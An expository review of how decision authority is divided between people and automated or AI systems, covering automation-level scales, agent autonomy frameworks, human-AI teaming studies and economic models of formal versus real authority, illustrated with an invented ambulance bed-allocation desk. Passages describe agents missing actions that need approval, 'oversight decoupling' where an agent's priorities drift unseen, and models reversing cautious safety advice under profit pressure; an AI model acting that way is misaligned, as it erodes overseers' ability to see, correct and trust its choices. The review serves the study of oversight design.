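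Patriot's history supports them. In his 2007 report, Hawley describes how 25 years of upgrades gradually turned the crews from operators into supervisors of an automatic system. The army did not change its training, procedures or staffing to match. It drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. Designers and testers gave little thought to which tasks would be left to the crew, or whether anyone could reasonably perform them. Recording a move from one level of automation to the next would not have identified those tasks or shown whether a crew could do them.

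In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy because they did not help designers. The board reasoned that a system performs many functions, and a person may control some while a computer handles others, so the system can be at several levels at once. The division can also change from one phase of a mission to the next. The board wanted designers to state which functions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the computer, for each phase and each rank in the chain of command.

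Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Woods in 2008 and accused them of factual and conceptual errors. Their model was more than a set of labels, because in their 2000 paper they also told designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on the people involved, including their workload and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. The model's four functions also address much of the board's complaint, because they let a system be at several levels at once. The field had also considered adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes while the work is going on. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history that Parasuraman and Wickens helped to write, covers the origins of this approach.

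The defenders also have experimental evidence. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that people with more automation did better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed. The losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. If that is right, designers have reason to mark the boundary between those two functions, even if they doubt the ten steps.

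Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to real control rooms. David Kaber, who had helped develop an automation scale, later proposed that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree, and want researchers to study the problems designers face in real workplaces instead of constrained, artificial tasks.

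Dekker and Woods's objection is more damaging to the four-function model than the board's. Rating each function separately shows that the bed program analyses at level 7 and selects at level 4, but not that the officer has stopped telephoning the wards after two years of approving lists. The scale is most useful for a narrower purpose, getting designers to specify what will happen if nobody responds.

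### Scales for AI agents

Researchers are again using levels, now to describe AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks such as researching a topic and writing a report on it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's remaining role.

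| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct all of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
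| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, reject, or supply something missing, such as a password |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts these five roles and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. This is a fair argument for keeping levels of some kind, since regulators need categories to assign duties to.

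At level 3, the agent takes the lead and the user advises it, reversing the usual direction of advice. Level 4 is closer to the duty officer's position, and Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever appears. They also note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. When it misses one, the user never sees the decision, just as the officer never saw patient E. They argue that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple click to go ahead, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent, which needs no approval.

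None of the five roles matches level 6, the veto level, where the person has a limited time to stop a particular action. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) compare their own five levels for AI agents with the ten older ones. Level 6 falls under two of their five, one for agents that carry out assigned tasks and one for agents that also start new subtasks. They treat autonomy as authority that depends on the task, the context and how the participants work together, so the same agent can hold different levels in different situations.

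Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They illustrate it by describing how one agent, given the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, would work at each of the five levels. Their proposed test fits this claim less well. Evaluators first run the agent without help and rate it at level 5 if it reaches a set score. Otherwise, they increase human involvement until it does. The test therefore measures how much help the agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability, unless its developers have built it to stop when nobody answers.

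Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, object that existing scales have only a few separate classes and that the choice among them is subjective. They propose a continuous score for each task, based on how far the agent delegates to, consults and collaborates with its user. They also separate authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. A bed program that may dispatch ambulances unasked, but checks with the officer every time, would have high authority and low autonomy. In a simulated supply chain, they found only a weak link between the autonomy score and costs. Higher autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those nearer the customer.

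*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from ExxonMobil, gives each system two ratings from 1 to 5, one for capability and one for the autonomy that the organisation allows. The organisation sets the autonomy rating no higher than the capability rating, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo the action, and who would be accountable. The paper compares the agent to an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask first. At permitted level 2 the agent only advises, at level 3 it acts under supervision, and at level 4 it pursues a goal without approval of each step.

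The paper describes two systems in use at the company, each kept one level of automation below what it could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to reverse once the equipment is down a well.

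The benefit of keeping the two ratings apart is that a better model raises the capability rating but leaves the permission unchanged until somebody decides to change it. But the permitted level does not guarantee that the person can use the authority it reserves for them. Zheng and colleagues argue that the field-report system's errors appear as flawed recommendations, which a human reviewer can catch. Yet one of their reasons for restricting the system is that nobody can verify its outputs against independent facts. An engineer who doubts a recommendation must therefore rely on professional judgement alone, across thousands of reports. Zheng and colleagues give no figures for how often engineers have caught a mistake.

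## The machine as a teammate

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work well together, and research on human-machine teaming takes up that question. It starts from what psychologists have learned since the 1950s about human teams, such as military crews. A machine in a team has its own job and must also coordinate with people whose work depends on it.

### Teams, tools and subordinates

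The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review focused on military operations, defines a team as a group whose members have separate roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. This interdependence distinguishes a team from a user with a tool and from subordinates with a supervisor. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a map, but the map does not depend on the soldier. People who each report to a superior officer and receive their own orders become a team only when they have to fit their work to one another's.

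By this test, the bed desk is hardly a team. The duty officer depends on the program's list, but the program produces the same list whatever she knows. Many researchers use the word more loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classifies 54 experiments on human-AI teams. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, a machine typically makes a recommendation and a person then decides. Much of the evidence about "teams" therefore concerns machine advice, and Hughes and Habli question whether findings about one type of team apply to another.

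### What a team player has to do

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, began with how people coordinate. People who work together enter into what the paper calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, relax their own short-term aims where necessary, and correct misunderstandings as they find them. Anyone about to drop out of the agreement must signal it, as a driver rushing someone to hospital does by switching on the hazard lights. The participants must also be able to predict and direct one another, and they must maintain common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

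A team needs more than a shared screen to have common ground, because the screen doesn't show who has taken in the information. During an army exercise that the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure.

Machines often fail to signal trouble. An aircraft's automation can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew may then take over late and unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early or too late. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build in, from the beginning, ways for users to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it.

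In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter a Basic Compact. Machines have since become fluent in conversation, but this does not guarantee common ground. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI systems, and mixed pairs as they repeatedly described figures to each other. In the mixed pairs, the person often proposed a convention for referring to a figure, and the AI did not adopt it.

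### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues turned these requirements into a method for designing robots. They distinguish hard dependencies, which the joint work requires, from soft ones, which only improve it. At the bed desk, the officer's approval is a hard dependency because no ambulance leaves without it. A note on her screen that the program had removed patient E would support a soft dependency, as would a way for her to tell the program that a ward is about to free a bed. In the researchers' experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

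The designer breaks the task into parts, lists what each part requires, and then marks who could do each part and who could help. The kinds of help the designer chooses to support determine what each participant must be able to see, predict and direct.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example at the bed desk |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Participants share the knowledge and assumptions relevant to the joint work | "Free" means a bed with a nurse, both in the program's data and to the officer |
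| Predictability | Each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them | The officer knows which requests the program will remove |
| Observability | Each can see the other's relevant status and knowledge | The screen marks estimates that rest on missing measurements |
| Directability | Each can influence what the other does | The officer tells the program to hold a bed, and the program warns her that B's transfer would block D's |

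Johnson and colleagues used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it.

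The team then had the robot play the sequence one step at a time, with the next movement shown on the operator's screen. But an operator who saw a mistake coming could still only abort and start again. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 such sequences in the competition's five hose runs and recovered from all eight that failed.

The team finished first, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. A competition is weak evidence for a design method, since the winners may have been better engineers. The history of the hose task is more informative because the same people tried three designs. At the second stage, the operator was much like a duty officer who can see and reject a proposal but cannot amend it.

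### Shared situation awareness

To coordinate, team members also need to understand the situation in compatible ways. The National Academies adopt Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels, illustrated here with the invented night at the bed desk.

1. Perceiving the relevant facts: patient D is waiting, and the university hospital has a free bed.
2. Understanding what they mean: D needs dialysis, and only that bed comes with it.
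3. Projecting what will happen next: if B takes the bed, D will have none.

The program's data covered the first two levels, and the officer could have looked them up. The plan went wrong at the third.

Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their job requires. Shared situation awareness is narrower and concerns only what several members need in common. An ambulance crew does not need D's laboratory values, but the crew, the officer and the program all need the same destination for D. The review treats shared awareness as close to common ground and favors it as a research concept because it has well-developed measures.

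### Mixed teams against all-human teams

*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes a study, reported between 2016 and 2018, in which teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The pilot, navigator and photographer exchanged text messages in sessions of about six and a half hours. Some teams consisted of three novices, some had a human expert as pilot, and some had a computer model as pilot.

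The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* reports that the teams with the computer pilot performed as well as the novice teams and worse than the teams with the expert. They also volunteered less information, and a second study with the same set-up found that they processed targets more slowly than all-human teams. The National Academies' explanation is that the model could communicate in restricted English but did not anticipate what its teammates would need to know, so they had to ask. The people then adopted the same pattern, and coordination broke down across the team. A later review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, links similar problems, especially during unexpected events, to machines' failure to anticipate.

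McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, got a more favourable result. They recruited 60 people online to run the fire, police and hazardous-materials services of a fictional city. Each emergency needed particular vehicles, often in a set order. The researchers compared ten all-human teams, ten teams with one AI member, ten with two, and ten all-AI teams over five rounds of five minutes each.

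The all-AI teams scored highest. Mixed teams with one AI member did as well as those with two, and both beat the all-human teams. But when people rated their team's shared knowledge, trust and interaction out of 100, the all-human teams averaged 74.82, while the mixed teams averaged 43.78 with one AI member and 43 with two.

The AI had trained on 200,000 iterations of the simulation, while the people had read instructions and watched short videos. It took no part in the chat, so nobody could ask it to change what it was doing. The mixed teams probably won because the AI was better at the task, so their win is not evidence that they worked well as teams. Their higher situation awareness scores are not evidence of this either, because the researchers calculated them from whether the right vehicles arrived in order and close together. These scores measure what a team did more than what its members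 perceived, understood or anticipated.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025), a larger and newer trial, randomly assigned 2,234 people to human-human or human-AI teams, which produced 11,024 advertisements. The human-AI teams made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while the human-human teams produced better images. When the advertisements ran, better text brought more clicks and longer viewing, and better images lowered the cost per click. Human-human teams were more productive when they exchanged more personal messages, but human-AI teams that did so produced fewer and worse advertisements. The link may not be causal, because teams that were already struggling may have chatted more.

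### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The National Academies' case for treating machines as teammates runs roughly as follows.

1. A team needs members with separate roles who depend on one another to reach a common goal. They need not all be human, since armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals.
2. A machine can be such a member if it has some autonomy and can work interdependently with people.
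3. The more capable a machine is, the more it needs to coordinate with people.
4. Researchers know a good deal about how human teams coordinate, adapt and back each other up, and designers can apply much of it to machines.
5. Designers will therefore build better systems if they treat the machine as a teammate.

The committee behind the review acknowledged that the AI systems of 2022 were far from being good teammates and offered the idea as a goal. The fourth premise is the least secure. The committee itself noted a gap in research on whether models of human teaming suit human-AI teams at all. Ju's finding about personal messages is one reason to doubt that they do. Another is McNeese and colleagues' finding that, among teams with human members, the best were the ones that felt least like teams to the people in them.

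Shneiderman, who prefers to call AI systems "supertools", objects to the conclusion. He asks whether designers can build a machine that matches the image of a perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". A navigator who had heard the computer pilot described as a teammate would have expected it to volunteer information, and it did not. He also worries about responsibility. If the service's board asks why patient D died, "the team chose B" is a poor answer when nobody can hold one member of the team, a program, to account.

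The committee replies that members of a team need not have equal ability, responsibility or authority. A search dog is part of a rescue team, but nobody thinks it is in command. The committee also advises against giving AI systems human-like features, because these mislead people. The reply is good on responsibility, since human teams also have leaders who answer for the result. It is weaker on expectations, because Shneiderman is worried about what users will take the word to mean, and few of them will read the committee's definition.

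Much of the dispute goes away once designers separate the requirements for a machine teammate from the word "teammate." Johnson and colleagues use the word, but a preview of the next movement and controls for changing it solved the problem in their hose task. Shneiderman could ask for both features in a supertool. A designer can include the features a team player needs and still call the machine a tool when training its users.

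### When the machine's plans change as it works

Klein, Woods and colleagues noticed in 2004 that making a machine more adaptable could also make it less predictable. AI agents make this problem worse. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary without experiments, describes three sources of uncertainty. An agent can revise its steps in the middle of a task, and it can produce fluent explanations that are hard to check. Its behavior can also change from one task to the next, because its developers have updated the model or because its memory or access to tools has changed.

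Predictability is the first requirement to go unmet. Suppose the service replaces the bed program with an agent that replans whenever it receives new information. At 22:05 the officer agrees to a plan that sends D to the university hospital. At 22:12 a ward reports another free bed, and the agent rearranges three transfers. The new plan may be better, but the officer is now telephoning wards about the old one.

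By then she has also lost common ground without knowing it. Human teams usually close such gaps by working together for longer. Lou and colleagues argue that this may not work with an agent, because what people have learned about it can become outdated when its priorities shift.

Failures of observability are harder to notice. The officer could find every new plan reasonable without noticing that the agent had begun to favour short journeys over large gains in survival. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling", in which people see the state of the task but not how the agent's way of choosing has changed. They therefore want to extend the third level of situation awareness to require that person and agent expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing aims. Their commentary does not specify how to measure this.

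Directability holds up best, since the officer can still stop the agent, but she needs to know when. Lou and colleagues suggest requiring fresh human authorisation before an agent extends its plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to other systems. If the agent must recognise these moments, it may miss some, as Feng and colleagues warned. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe a more reliable arrangement, in which people set limits that work without the machine's cooperation. For instance, the ambulance service could refuse any dispatch that lacks a code from the officer.

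### Who leads, and when leadership may pass

The National Academies treat who leads a group as a separate question from whether it is a team, and say that the control structure depends on the mission or task. They add that researchers generally want a human in charge, because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and work better when closely engaged.

Most experiments build leadership into the design without testing it. Hughes and Habli classified 29 of the 54 experiments as having one leader throughout, 22 as having several leaders at once, and three as rotating leadership. People managed others in 20 experiments and AI did in two, whereas AI advised in 32 and people did in four.

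Klein, Woods and colleagues say that participants must be "mutually directable", meaning that each can redirect the other, but their challenge on the subject covers only people directing the machine. Johnson and colleagues also include machines directing people, and they count warnings and suggestions as forms of direction. A program that warns the officer about D directs her in this sense, but it only influences her, because she can ignore the warning. A program that refused to release the bed would take part of her decision authority.

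Leadership can also pass without anyone deciding it should. A robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001 showed its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. In the case of the iced wing, control passes the other way, from the machine to a crew who did not know they would need to take over.

In both cases, the Basic Compact would require whoever is about to drop out to say so first. An officer starting a long call would mark herself as away, and control would pass to a second officer, to the program or to nobody, whichever the service had chosen beforehand. Experiments offer little help with that choice because leadership rarely rotates in them, and Hughes and Habli found none in which the leader was someone outside the team, such as the managers who would write the bed desk's rule but have gone home.

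## Formal authority and real authority

Whoever writes the bed desk's rules has to settle whose choice goes ahead when the officer and the program disagree. Economists first developed a theory of this kind of choice for organisations made up only of people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, base it on the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

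### How information becomes authority

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, which in economics means anyone who acts for someone else. They face several possible projects that look alike at first, and at least one would cause a large loss. The principal and the agent can each investigate, and putting in more effort makes them more likely to learn what every project is worth. The agent then recommends the project that suits him best.

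If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the agent recommended. If she has learned nothing, she can do nothing, choose blindly or accept his recommendation. Doing nothing earns nothing, and a blind choice might bring a loss. The agent's preferred option earns her something as long as their interests overlap, so she accepts it. The agent then has real authority without formal authority, because the principal still has the right to overrule him but no good reason to use it.

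At 22:10 the duty officer was in the principal's position. She had good reason to approve the list, because she had no findings of her own and leaving both beds empty would have helped nobody.

According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate has more real authority when, among other conditions, the superior has too much to supervise, the decision is urgent, or several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. The first two conditions apply to an officer with nine calls waiting. *AI as Strategist* adds that a machine needs less formal authority where its analysis is better. The paper assumes that people find AI credible in fields with plenty of data, so AI can prevail there by influence alone.

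The right to decide is still worth something to an uninformed principal. In one variant of the 1997 model, she refuses to approve a project until the agent gives her evidence that it isn't the costly one. The officer could likewise refuse any proposal that doesn't show which other patients it would keep from getting a bed, if the program can check this and the bed assignments can wait.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the agent starts work without asking and the principal can stop the work later at a cost, so she intervenes only when a lot is at stake. The officer is in much the same position whenever the program reserves a bed before she approves the transfer.

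### A model with a machine in it

In the 1997 model, the principal has to investigate for herself. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give her a machine that investigates for her at no extra cost, and ask whether she should give formal authority to the machine or to a human agent. At the bed desk, the principal would now be the service's board, and the agent would be the officer. The model's letters are unrelated to the patients' letters.

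| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | What the organisation gains from its best option |
| b | What the person gains from their own favourite option |
| α (alpha) | The share of B that the organisation still gets if the person's favourite goes ahead |
| β (beta) | The share of b that the person still gets if the organisation's best option goes ahead |
| E | The chance that the machine finds the organisation's best option |
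| e | The chance that the person learns what the options are worth, which rises with effort |
| g(e) | The cost of that effort to the person |

Suppose the board wants the greatest gain in survival, while the officer also wants to avoid quarrels with the receiving hospitals. If α is 0.9, her preferred plan gives the board 90% of the gain it would get from its own preferred plan. If β is 0.5, the board's preferred plan is worth half as much to her as her own.

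The model then runs in four steps.

1. The organisation gives the final say to the person or to the machine. Giving it to the machine means carrying out the machine's choice whenever it has one.
2. The person decides how hard to work.
3. Whichever side lacks the final say reports what it has found, and the other side can verify the report.
4. The side with the final say picks an option. If neither has found anything, nothing happens and the organisation gains nothing.

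Under human authority, the person learns the payoffs with probability e and then chooses their favourite option. Otherwise, they accept the machine's recommendation, if there is one.

- Organisation's payoff: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Person's payoff: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

Under machine authority, the machine's choice goes ahead with probability E, and the person's findings count only when the machine has found nothing.

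- Organisation's payoff: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Person's payoff: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The person works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Under human authority, success brings b, but the person would have received Eβb on average from the machine's recommendation anyway. Under machine authority, success brings b only if the machine has failed, which happens with probability 1 − E. Writing g′(e) for the cost of a little more effort gives two conditions:

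- Human authority: g′(e) = (1 − βE)b
- Machine authority: g′(e) = (1 − E)b

Because β is at most 1, the person works at least as hard with the final say as without it. When the machine has the final say, the person is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it. The person's effort also falls as the machine improves, whoever has the final say.

Delegating to a machine is different from delegating to a person. In the 1997 model, a main reason to give a subordinate the final say is that the subordinate then investigates harder. A machine searches equally well with or without the final say, so the organisation gains no extra search from the machine by delegating to it and loses some of the person's.

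### When a mediocre machine does harm

Suppose B = 100, b = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and effort costs e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then e, so the person's effort is 1 − 0.5E under human authority and 1 − E under machine authority.

If a machine finds the best option 30% of the time, a person with the final say chooses an effort of 0.85, and the organisation gets 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 0.3 × 100 = 81.0. If the machine has the final say, the person's effort drops to 0.7 and the organisation gets 30 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 90 = 74.1.

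| E | Effort under human authority | Payoff under human authority | Effort under machine authority | Payoff under machine authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1.00 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 81.0 | 0.70 | 74.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 81.0 | 0.40 | 74.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 90.0 | 0.10 | 90.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 95.0 | 0.00 | 100.0 |

The organisation gets 90 points without a machine and nine fewer with the 30% machine, even when the person keeps the final say. The person makes less effort because they can fall back on the machine, which usually fails. Giving the machine authority produces a better result than giving it to the person once E exceeds 0.875, but it is better than having no machine only when E is above about 0.889.

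The working paper also gives a shortcut for cost functions of this type, but the shortcut appears to invert the ratio of the two efforts. At E = 0.3, it would favour machine authority, even though the payoff is 6.9 points lower than under human authority. The paper's general condition is correct and agrees with the table.

The example also depends on the person always finding the answer when working alone. If b were 0.5, she would find it half the time, and adding the 30% machine under human authority would raise the payoff from 45 to 55.5. With the other values unchanged, adding this machine lowers the payoff only if the person alone would succeed more than about 77% of the time. An organisation therefore has most to lose from a mediocre machine where its staff are already good.

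Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a worse machine than it could have. It might choose what they call an "unreliable" AI, so that the person keeps looking, or an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends options the person dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. In the example at E = 0.3, an antagonistic machine would at best restore the 90 points that the organisation had without any machine, so switching the machine off would be simpler. Hiding the machine's answer until the officer has finished her own search would not help either. In the model she already chooses her effort before seeing the answer, and she eases off because she expects one.

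### Recruiters with better and worse machines

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to Big Think, recruiters with higher-quality AI did worse than those with lower-quality AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve over time, while the others stayed more alert and critical.

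This supports the claim that people work less when the machine is better. It does not test whether they work less when they lose the final say, because the comparison was between better and worse machines. Evidence on that question is harder to find. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers for a framework on workplace design and found few that dealt with the allocation of decision authority.

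### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows E. In their basic model, they also assume that the machine either finds the best option or gives no answer, whereas the bed program always prints a list. If the machine in the example always recommended something, and its wrong options were worth nothing, nobody would ever turn to the person under machine authority. She would stop working, and the payoff at E = 0.3 would fall from 74.1 to 30.

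In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans, one of the earlier model's three authors, drops the assumption that users know how reliable the machine is on the task in front of them. He compares an AI system to a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight metres, where the long spans are unsafe. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. A test score that gives every span equal weight therefore understates the risk users face. Adding pylons shortens every span but leaves the bridge just as uneven.

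Gans finds that a machine may be worth using for someone who can see where it is reliable, even if it would not be for someone who cannot. The same holds for authority in the worked example. Suppose the machine finds the best option 95% of the time in half the cases and 20% of the time in the rest. If nobody can tell the two kinds of case apart, the best payoff with the machine is 80.7, so the organisation should do without it. If both the organisation and the person can tell, the organisation can give the machine the final say where it is reliable and switch it off elsewhere, for an average payoff of 92.6. A bed program that marked its weak estimates could therefore be worth more than one with somewhat higher average accuracy.

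People may also misjudge the AI's average accuracy. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between reviewing the AI's output and starting new tasks. Suppose, in this model, that each task takes an hour to set up and that another hour's work gets it right 63% of the time without AI. In 100 hours, a worker without AI completes about 32 tasks correctly. With an AI that gets 30% of tasks right, a worker who knows its accuracy completes about 38 correctly. A worker who believes the same AI gets 50% right stops reviewing and completes 30 correctly, fewer than without AI.

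Underestimating the AI also wastes time, but in Qi and Wang's model, a larger AI system never makes the results worse when people underestimate it. Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct people's beliefs about the AI, partly because people often learn whether the machine was right only when they follow it, as at the bed desk.

### Moving authority as evidence arrives

If E is uncertain, an organisation can start cautiously and adjust. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the machine's authority as a weight between 0 and 1 on its recommendation. The organisation combines that recommendation with one from an independently validated process, and changes the weight as it gathers evidence about the machine's reliability. The evidence comes mainly from outside checks, because a machine's stated confidence can be high when its answers are poor.

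In simulations, Dixon compared this method with five simpler ones. It scored highest when the machine was fragile, improving or good, but a method that moved straight back towards the validated process did better when the machine stayed poor. The comparison somewhat favours Dixon's method, because it chooses weights to maximise the same objective used for scoring. A weight also suits some decisions better than others. An investor can put 60% of the recommended sum into a share, but the service must either send patient D to the university hospital or not. At the bed desk, the nearest equivalent would be to vary which cases the program settles alone.

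*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines machines whose failures come in clusters, so a person may need to take back control for a while. In its baseline simulations, when human operation had a higher fixed cost, people held control for less time but worked harder while they had it. Lower costs could improve the overall score even when incidents increased. A service that used such a method would therefore have to decide how many more incidents it would accept for a given saving before it let a program allocate authority.

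### When the person gives the decision away

In the model of Athey and colleagues, the organisation decides who has authority, and that decision stays in effect. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker chooses whether to do a task, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker bears the effort, while the institution bears most of the loss from a mistake.

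In their illustrative settings, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. When a worker cannot detect the AI's errors and doing a task takes four units of effort, delegating without checking raises the worker's own payoff from 0.5 to 3.1 but lowers the institution's from 6.3 to 4.9. When a worker is good at detecting errors and checks the AI's work after delegating, the institution's payoff rises to about 8.1. Neither worker has misjudged the AI. A small difference in the ability to check can also move a worker from doing every task to delegating every task, so an institution may get little warning of the change.

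A worker whose job description gives them the final say can still keep formal authority while letting the machine have real authority. Paying for good results helps less as the machine improves, because checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a bonus for correct results has to be ten times as large to make the same amount of checking worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people working grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

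### Options that someone else has framed

The machine in the 2020 model also has no influence over which options exist or how people see them. It can report what it has found, and the person can verify the report. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) places authority earlier, at the stage when the options are formed. The cutoff that removed patient E is an example.

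Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep formal sign-off. Part of that authority then belongs to the company that trained the system, because customers can change their instructions to the system but not its training.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either monitoring it or halting production. Park first recorded each model's usual answer, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. When a model had favoured the cautious option, Park counted how often the pressure reversed its majority recommendation.

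| Model | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before the developer's training in instructions and values | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

A food company might welcome a system that would not trade safety for profit. The pressures were also general statements about the company and gave no new facts about the contamination, so the results do not show that the models would give the same answer after receiving a fact that should change it.

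Park's other experiment is more troubling for a manager who relies on the advice. The Llama model ranked five groups by priority in ordinary business decisions. It put shareholders first 69% of the time before the training and 28% after, while the share of rankings that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. Either order may be defensible, but a manager who sees only the finished ranking cannot tell that the developer's training has changed it.

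## How to measure who made the decision

Park's experiments recorded how a model's advice changes with training and pressure, but they included no managers, so they could not show whether anyone would have followed the advice. To measure that, a researcher has to vary the advice people get and watch what they decide.

### The counterfactual test

To measure who made the decision, a researcher can change the machine's advice at random and see whether the person's choices change with it. Counting how often the person agrees with the machine isn't enough. If the duty officer approves 90% of the program's proposals, she may be following the program, or she may have reached the same conclusions herself because the proposals are good. To tell which, the researcher needs to know what she would have chosen if the advice had been different.

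Suppose that on many nights two plans for the beds are about equally good, and a coin toss settles which one the program proposes. One officer chooses plan 1 on 90% of the nights when the program proposes it and on 80% of the nights when it proposes plan 2, so the advice shifts her choices by 10 percentage points. A second officer also chooses plan 1 on 90% of the nights when the program proposes it, but on only 10% of the nights when it proposes plan 2, so the advice shifts her choices by 80 points. Someone who saw only the nights when the program proposed plan 1 would think the two officers equally independent. Both have formal authority, but the program has most of the real authority over the second officer's decisions.

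The coin toss is essential because without it, the program would tend to propose plan 1 on nights when plan 1 was better, and a good officer would choose that plan more often on those nights anyway. The toss also limits where anyone can use the test, because the service could not ethically propose a plan it knew to be worse for real patients.

### Why 86% means 72 points

In a trial published in October 2026, analysts' choices matched an AI agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time. With two options, they would match half the time even if the agent had no influence. The agent raised the rate by 36 points out of a possible 50, so its effect was larger than the 36-point gap alone suggests.

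Analysts choose between two options, X and Y. When the agent favours X, 86% of analysts choose X. When it favours Y, 86% choose Y and 14% choose X. Changing the agent's preference from Y to X therefore raises the share who choose X from 14% to 86%, an effect of 72 percentage points.

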